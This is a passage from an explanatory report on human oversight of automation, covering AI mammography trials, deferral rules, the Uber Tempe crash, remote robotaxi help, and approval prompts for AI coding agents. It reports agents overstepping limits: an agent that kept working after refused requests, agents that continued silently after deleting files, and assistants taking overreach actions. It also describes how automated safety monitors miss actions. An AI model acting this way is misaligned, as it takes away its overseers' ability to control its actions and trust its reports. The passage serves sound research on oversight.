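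Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly afterwards.

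| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

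Here, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it passed that test. But chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, but the reduction is not an established effect of AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the 12% fall nonsignificant.

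The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within the follow-up period. Finding such a cancer early helps a woman only if it would have harmed her later. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This is reassuring, though the trial does not show whether fewer women will die.

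MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether the AI could clear women on its own. The trial also combined risk scores with marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed. All four sites used the same AI system and make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced.

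ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI was no worse than two radiologists at finding cancer, within the study's margin, and that AI alone also met that standard. The review advises against averaging such trials with MASAI because they were designed to answer different questions. ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI as a third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A high AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it, which guards against human omissions but adds work.

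### When cases go to the wrong place

A deferral rule can't catch an error if the AI underestimates its own chance of being wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 head scans come from patients who have had brain surgery. The AI gets 20 of these scans wrong but puts its chance of error at 2%. With a 5% threshold, it keeps all 100, at an average cost of 200 each instead of the 50 a person would have cost. Even an excellent radiologist can't correct the 20 errors, because she never sees the scans. Madras and colleagues cite earlier work on how difficult it is for a model to learn to identify the cases it can't predict reliably, particularly rare ones.

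The hospital can have people check a random sample of the cases that the AI keeps. This works well for common errors, but a 5% sample would have only about a 64% chance of including any of those 20, so the hospital should check a larger share of cases from unusual groups of patients. MASAI had a stronger safeguard, since a radiologist read even the mammograms with the lowest scores.

Drift can make a good rule fail later. Mozannar and Sontag's proof assumes that future cases come from the same population as the training data. If a new scanner raises the AI's true error rate from 2% to 8% but the AI still estimates it at 2%, the system still defers no cases. Each case then has an expected cost of 80, compared with 50 if a person handled it. Reviewers' error rates can also change through staff turnover, tiredness or deskilling. If their error rate rises from 3% to 6%, the threshold should rise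 from 5% to 8%.

#### Only the hardest cases

Deferral also changes which cases people receive. A radiologist who is wrong 3% of the time overall might be wrong on 1% of easy scans, which make up 80% of the total, and on 11% of hard ones. If the AI takes all the easy scans, her error rate rises to 11% although she is as skilled as before. A hard scan should then go to her only if the AI's chance of error is above 13%, rather than the 5% threshold based on her overall average. A hospital that uses the 5% threshold would send her a hard scan on which the AI has a 10% chance of error, at an expected cost of 130, when leaving it with the AI would have an expected cost of 100.

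Mozannar and Sontag's photograph test shows a mild version of this. Their figures imply that the simulated person was right on about 93% of the photographs the AI deferred, compared with 95.2% of all photographs. Real people may do worse still, because hard cases take longer and a day of them is more tiring. But errors and disease are more common among deferred cases, which should make people less likely to miss them. The single readers in MASAI had the reverse problem with low-scoring mammograms, where cancers should be rarer than in ordinary screening.

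#### Too few reviewers

The cost rule assumes that someone is free to review every case it defers. Suppose 300 cases a day exceed the 5% threshold but the staff can review only 120 carefully. The hospital should give them the 120 cases where review saves most, rather than rush them through all 300. If the staff's error rate is 3% on all cases, these are the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. If the AI's chance of error is 12% on the least risky of the 120, the working threshold rises to 12%, as if each review cost 90 instead of 20. The AI decides the other 180, although people would have done better on them. Enough extra staff time for one more review a day would save nearly 70, after subtracting the review's cost of 20.

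*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers the German breast screening programme, reports that radiologists are already in short supply and that their workload is expected to grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. MASAI kept the demand for second readings predictable because only about a tenth of mammograms scored 10. However, a limit based on workload may not be the point where a second reading stops being worthwhile.

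### What organisations find workable

Many organisations now use generative AI for tasks such as drafting documents, where there may be no single right answer and no reliable estimate of the chance of error. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations oversee such systems, in both regulated and unregulated settings. They found three recurring arrangements:

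| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation | Produces an output | The end user verifies it |
| AI-supported work | Contributes at set checkpoints | Do the core of the work |
| AI-led workflow | Carries out a sequence of steps | Supervise at set gates and handle exceptions |

Only the AI-led workflow resembles deferral. For example, an insurer might let an AI assess routine claims while staff approve large payments and take over unusual claims. The staff would then depend on the AI to recognise unusual claims, and could have the same problems as a radiologist with confident errors and hard cases.

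Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice of arrangement to six characteristics of the task and argue that using a single form of oversight for every use fails. Their qualitative study examines what organisations consider workable, which may differ from what catches the most errors. An insurer could find an AI-led workflow manageable because few claims reach its staff, even if the system does not send them the claims it gets wrong.

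## Watching running systems and taking over in time

Staff who supervise an AI-led workflow are "on the loop", meaning the work goes ahead unless they step in. An insurance clerk who spots an odd claim can usually set it aside for later. But the supervisor of a chemical plant or a self-driving car may have only minutes or seconds to notice a failure and take control, and the failure can keep doing harm in the meantime.

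### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automating a process can make its human operators more important but less able to do their job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and operators take over when something goes wrong.

She argues that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so they leave the rest to operators. Many of these leftover tasks come up only when the process is already failing.

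Those tasks need skills that operators no longer practise. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the change is smooth. Beginners overcorrect, so the process swings around the target. After a long period of watching a computer do the work, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They may also be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. A fault also makes the plant harder to control, so they need more skill than usual.

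Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which is close to what researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators who suddenly have to take over from a computer don't have that time and must act on very little information.

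Watching the computer is also hard. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens if the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the company may have installed the computer because it considered human judgment inadequate.

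#### Matching the response to the speed of failure

Bainbridge's advice on who should respond depends largely on how quickly a failure develops:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The system shuts itself down |
| Operators have several minutes to work out what is wrong | They can shut it down by hand |
| There is less time, but enough for a drilled reaction | Operators practise often on a realistic simulator, and automation handles any actions they have no time for |
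| The failure takes a few seconds and comes without warning | Automation responds; if it can't do so reliably and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process |

She also suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, a controller might keep opening a valve to make up for a leak, while the pressure reading stays normal.

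She warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. This seems to count against planting errors to keep people alert. Airport baggage software avoids part of this problem by telling screeners straight away that a threat was fictional. A plant can't safely do the same with real faults, so a simulator is a better place for planted faults.

Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) returned to her argument three decades later and used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

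### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Bainbridge drew on scattered studies and examples, but later experiments tested part of her argument directly. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two versions of a system with different levels of automation. A version counted as more automated if it took on a later stage of the task or did more of the work within a stage. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

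The experiments measured different things, so the meta-analysis compared rankings instead of scores. It used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. For workload, a negative value means people felt less burdened with more automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
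| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help during normal operation and hurt when people had to take over. The link with workload fell just short of statistical significance. Tau measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large, so a plant can't use these figures to estimate how many more accidents to expect after a failure.

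The trade-off appeared steepest where the system went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure comes from only two experiments, because the others did not measure manual performance after a failure. People who still choose each action plausibly have to follow the situation more closely. If so, a radiologist who signs AI-drafted reports would cope less well when the AI fails than one who only sees suspect regions marked.

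Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict performance in complex work, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts, too few to show how much experience protects people.

More automation can also make a system safer even if its operators get worse at recovering from failures. Suppose a system fails 20 times in a million hours and its operators recover from 80% of the failures, which leaves 4 accidents. A more automated version fails only 5 times in the same period, but its operators are out of practice and recover from only half of the failures, which leaves 2.5 accidents. If the more automated version failed 10 times, it would cause 5 accidents and be more dangerous than the old one.

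### The steps of a takeover

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. The machine then needs time to react. A takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + understand + choose + act < time available − time the machine needs to respond

A conditionally automated car drives itself in certain conditions and sounds an alert for the driver to take over when it can't continue. A driver who is reading a message when the alert sounds might take one second to look up, two to see that the traffic ahead has stopped, one to decide to brake and half a second to reach the pedal. At 60 miles per hour, the car would cover about 400 feet in those 4.5 seconds, before it begins to slow down.

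A louder alert mainly shortens the first step and does little for the second, which depends on how much the driver already knows about the road. A review of earlier research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving, both in highly automated cars and with adaptive cruise control, which only regulates speed and distance. But *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload and attention as mixed for drivers of partially automated cars, which steer and brake but require the driver to watch the road all the time.

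Designers also need to know how much takeover times vary, because the average doesn't show how many drivers are slow. Suppose half of drivers take over within 3 seconds but one in ten needs more than 6. If the times follow a typical skewed curve, the mean is about 3.5 seconds, but about 17 drivers in 100 would take over too late after a 5-second warning. With a 10-second warning, about one in 100 would be too late.

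A fast takeover can still be a bad one. A driver may grab the wheel within two seconds without knowing that there is a motorcycle beside her, and a test that measures only the time until her hands touch the wheel would count this as a success.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

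| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
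| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never predicted her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

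#### What Uber set the software not to do

When only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

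In signal detection terms, Uber had set a high threshold for emergency braking and relied on the operator to handle hazards the software did not brake for. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's test with a real car and a moving dummy also showed that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed.

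#### What the operator was doing

A phone account belonging to Vasquez streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 1.9 to 3.5 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The shortest estimate starts when the road straightened, and the longest when the radar detected her.

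The car's records also show that about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. A single takeover is a poor guide to what she could do in an emergency, but at that pace she would have met only the longer of the two deadlines. The final alert left her 0.2 seconds. Even an alert when the software recognised the emergency would have left her only 1.2 seconds.

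#### The company's part

Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. It required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and banned phones, but it rarely checked that they complied. Cameras recorded the operators, and managers who reviewed recordings between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the phone rule. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez.

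Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. Uber relied on her to intervene when needed but had done little to keep her attentive.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerted operators when they looked away for several seconds, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own software brake hard to make a crash less severe.

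#### The prosecutions

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and insufficient state oversight of testing. NTSB investigations do not assign legal liability.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to decide on charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the Yavapai office did not explain its reasons further.

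Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. A court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

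The two sides disagreed about what had distracted her. Her lawyers said that she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. Her lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charge, so she alone bore the criminal blame, as the person nearest to the failure.

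### One supervisor for several systems

Vasquez had one car to watch. Many companies hope to save labour by giving one person several machines, and Olsen and Goodrich's research on robots offers a rough limit on how many:

number of systems = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it. If a delivery robot can run for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, one supervisor can handle 12/3 + 1 = 5 robots. After helping one robot, the supervisor has 12 minutes to help the other four before the first needs help again.

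This leaves her no spare time, and it only works if the robots need help in turn. Suppose instead that the times vary randomly around the same averages, and the robots stop independently of one another and wait for her. A standard queueing calculation gives these results:

| Robots | Share of time she is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 20% | 0.6 minutes |
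| 3 | 55% | 38% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 3.7 minutes |

With five robots, more than two-thirds of calls already have to wait, even though the supervisor is free for a fifth of her time, so her free time is not a good reason to give her a sixth. A robot stopped on a quiet pavement can probably wait four minutes, but one stopped on a railway crossing can't. The company should therefore base the number of robots on the longest wait it can tolerate, rather than on how busy the supervisor is.

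Interaction time also has to include the time she needs to understand what a robot was doing before it needed help. If that adds 2 minutes to the 3 she spends helping, the formula gives 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, so she can handle three robots instead of five. A company that measures only the time she spends giving commands will overestimate how many robots she can supervise.

### Remote help for robotaxis

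Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so people often have to help them over a network. In remote assistance, staff look at the car's camera images and answer a question or suggest a route, but the car still steers and brakes by itself. For example, an assistant might confirm that a lane is closed and that the car may go around the cones. In remote driving, the person controls the steering and brakes, so any delay in the connection matters much more. With a half-second delay, a car going 45 miles per hour travels 33 feet before a command reaches it.

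Remote assistance could not have prevented a crash like the one in Tempe. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and an assistant would have needed longer than that just to open the call and look at the images. A robotaxi must handle such emergencies by itself and request help only when it can safely wait for an answer. It must also detect that it needs help, so, as with any deferral rule, it won't send a request if it misreads the road with high confidence.

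The formula for several systems gives a first estimate of how many assistants a company needs. Suppose it runs 400 robotaxis, and each drives for 39 minutes on average between one-minute calls. One assistant could handle 40 cars if the calls never overlapped, so the company would need at least 10 assistants. Suppose it puts 20 on duty and lets any of them answer any car. If calls come independently, fewer than one call in 100 has to wait. Sharing the calls helps a lot, because cars don't have to wait for one busy assistant while another is idle.

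But robotaxis in the same city can all run into the same problem. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and 200 cars stop and call at once. Each of the company's 20 assistants now has 10 calls to answer. Even if every call still takes only a minute, the average wait is 4.5 minutes and the last cars wait 9. Meanwhile, the stopped cars may block traffic and cause other robotaxis to call. The company would need 67 assistants to answer all 200 calls within two minutes.

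One assistant for every 20 cars can therefore be more than enough on a normal day and far too few in a power cut. To judge this ratio, a regulator would need to know how often the cars call, how long each call takes, and how many cars could need help at the same time. It should also check that the ratio counts only the assistants on duty, not everyone on the payroll. A company can reduce the surge in calls by designing its cars to cross junctions safely when the traffic lights are out, or at least to pull over where they don't block an ambulance.

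## Approving the actions of AI agents

A robotaxi calls for help only when it gets stuck. Many AI agents stop far more often, because their makers have put a person back in the loop by setting the agents to ask for approval before any step that might do harm.

### How an agent asks permission

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why her program fails its tests. A language model chooses each step, such as reading a file or running a command. A program called a harness carries out the step and passes the result back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. Before some steps, the harness pauses and shows the developer the command the model proposed. She can allow it once, refuse it, or set a standing rule, such as "don't ask again for commands like this".

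A prompt that asks the user to approve an AI agent's action is at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. If the user sets a rule that always allows a kind of command, those commands move to level 7 or above, where the user can at best find out about them after they have run.

Refusing a step may restrict an AI agent less than the user expects. Agents normally look for another way to finish the task, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners. One interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to rule out a whole approach, such as anything that needs a certain password, not just the single step of reading the password file.

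### Why a single step is hard to judge

A developer who approves an AI agent's command sees one step out of hundreds and has to predict what it will do, whereas a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan has the images in front of her. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) says that in most products the approval prompt shows only the raw command on a single line.

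Even an expert may not recognise from a command what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" on a command line normally stands for that directory. To catch this in an approval prompt, the user would have had to notice a missing backslash or quotation mark.

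Users may also discover the harm late. In the reports that showed when users noticed, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Users can't rely on asking the agent instead of checking, because in 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the reports that showed whether users could recover their losses, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People tend to publish dramatic failures, so these percentages don't describe ordinary sessions.

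Sometimes a step is harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the agent is about to break the user's instruction.

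Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Everyone decided on six safe requests and six unsafe ones:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
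| The same, plus the user's instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, plus a summary of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the summary would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People were more cautious with the summary than with the short description, and they were also better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Their sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The summary's advantage over the full log was uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

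The better prompts also take more time. At 100 prompts a day, a user would spend roughly 55 minutes on prompts with the summary, compared with 27 on prompts with the short description. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. People at work would see far fewer unsafe requests and would probably miss a larger share of them, as reviewers do with rare errors.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

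Users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented to them, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the agent.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous. The figure for plans shows that users do reject some of what they review, but they may reject a plan because they want something else, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

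An experiment in the same post gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

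The testers would have added little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode had wrongly allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful workers from the start.

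#### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A developer who sees a command that would wipe her own company's database has more reason to stop, and she may recognise the database's name. But she may also be less careful than the testers, who knew that someone was watching, especially if she has a deadline.

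Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had generally chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, so the results probably overstate how well an automated check works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a harder test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few actions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly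 treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

### When users set the rules themselves

People who click through prompts might do better to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it took 18 actions involving email, travel, payments and personal data. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Prompts described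 every action in plain language.

| Design | Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The participant | 60% | 18 |
| Automated review | An AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant | 54% | 10 |
| Standing rules | The participant's rules on spending, sending, deleting and private information | 40% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

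The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions went ahead automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping anything the tasks required, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Some participants had said in advance that the assistant should never take certain actions, but they approved 24 of 56 such actions when prompted.

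Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among those who had to decide on every action. Selection may explain part of that gap, because people who wanted to forbid something could do so with a "never" rule and got no prompt. But selection can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total, and Yan's experiment doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already taken precautions. Participants with standing rules did not report feeling any less in control than the others.

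This result is somewhat uncertain because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, at 25 points, but the group then had only 16 people. The study also covered only one short simulated day and four broad categories. People might find it easier to commit to more specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients.

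### What human approval is worth

People who approved each action stopped 60% of overreach in Yan's experiment, but only 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as a purchase and its price, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands. Seven of the 18 actions that Yan's participants judged were overreach, while Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless prompts before the single dangerous one.

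The studies also counted different things as failures. No sensible tester would want a clearly dangerous command to run, but many of Yan's participants may have liked some of what was counted as overreach. Of those who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach. They may also have wanted some of the other actions they allowed, so Yan's figures probably understate how well people protect their own interests.

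The studies' findings on automated checks are also compatible, because the checks had different powers. Auto mode can block an action, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. In Yan's experiment, the AI model could only refer an action to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

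Developers often write standing rules that permit too much, whereas Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that left the decision open. According to Anthropic, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had, as of June 2026, written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

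Together, the two experiments suggest that human approval is most useful when prompts are few, written in plain language and about what the user wants, and least useful for a long stream of technical commands. Nobody has yet tested this directly by varying the wording, number and danger of the prompts in one study.

### How practice changes with experience

With experience, developers tend to move from approving steps to watching the agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one message and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

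Anthropic thinks experienced users are still supervising, but on the loop rather than in it. The data fit this, but they also fit less reassuring explanations. For example, experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A developer who interrupts to correct a misunderstanding may still miss a command that deletes the wrong files.

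Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. In the survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor predictor of how carefully they review actions, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the code.

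Developers who gave agents more freedom didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they tended to check requests less closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the link remained.

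Surveys may also make people look more careful than they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so they can't show how common these habits are among developers in general.

### Asking less often

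In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could not see into or control much. Several other designs try to save human attention for the decisions where it matters.

#### Approving the plan

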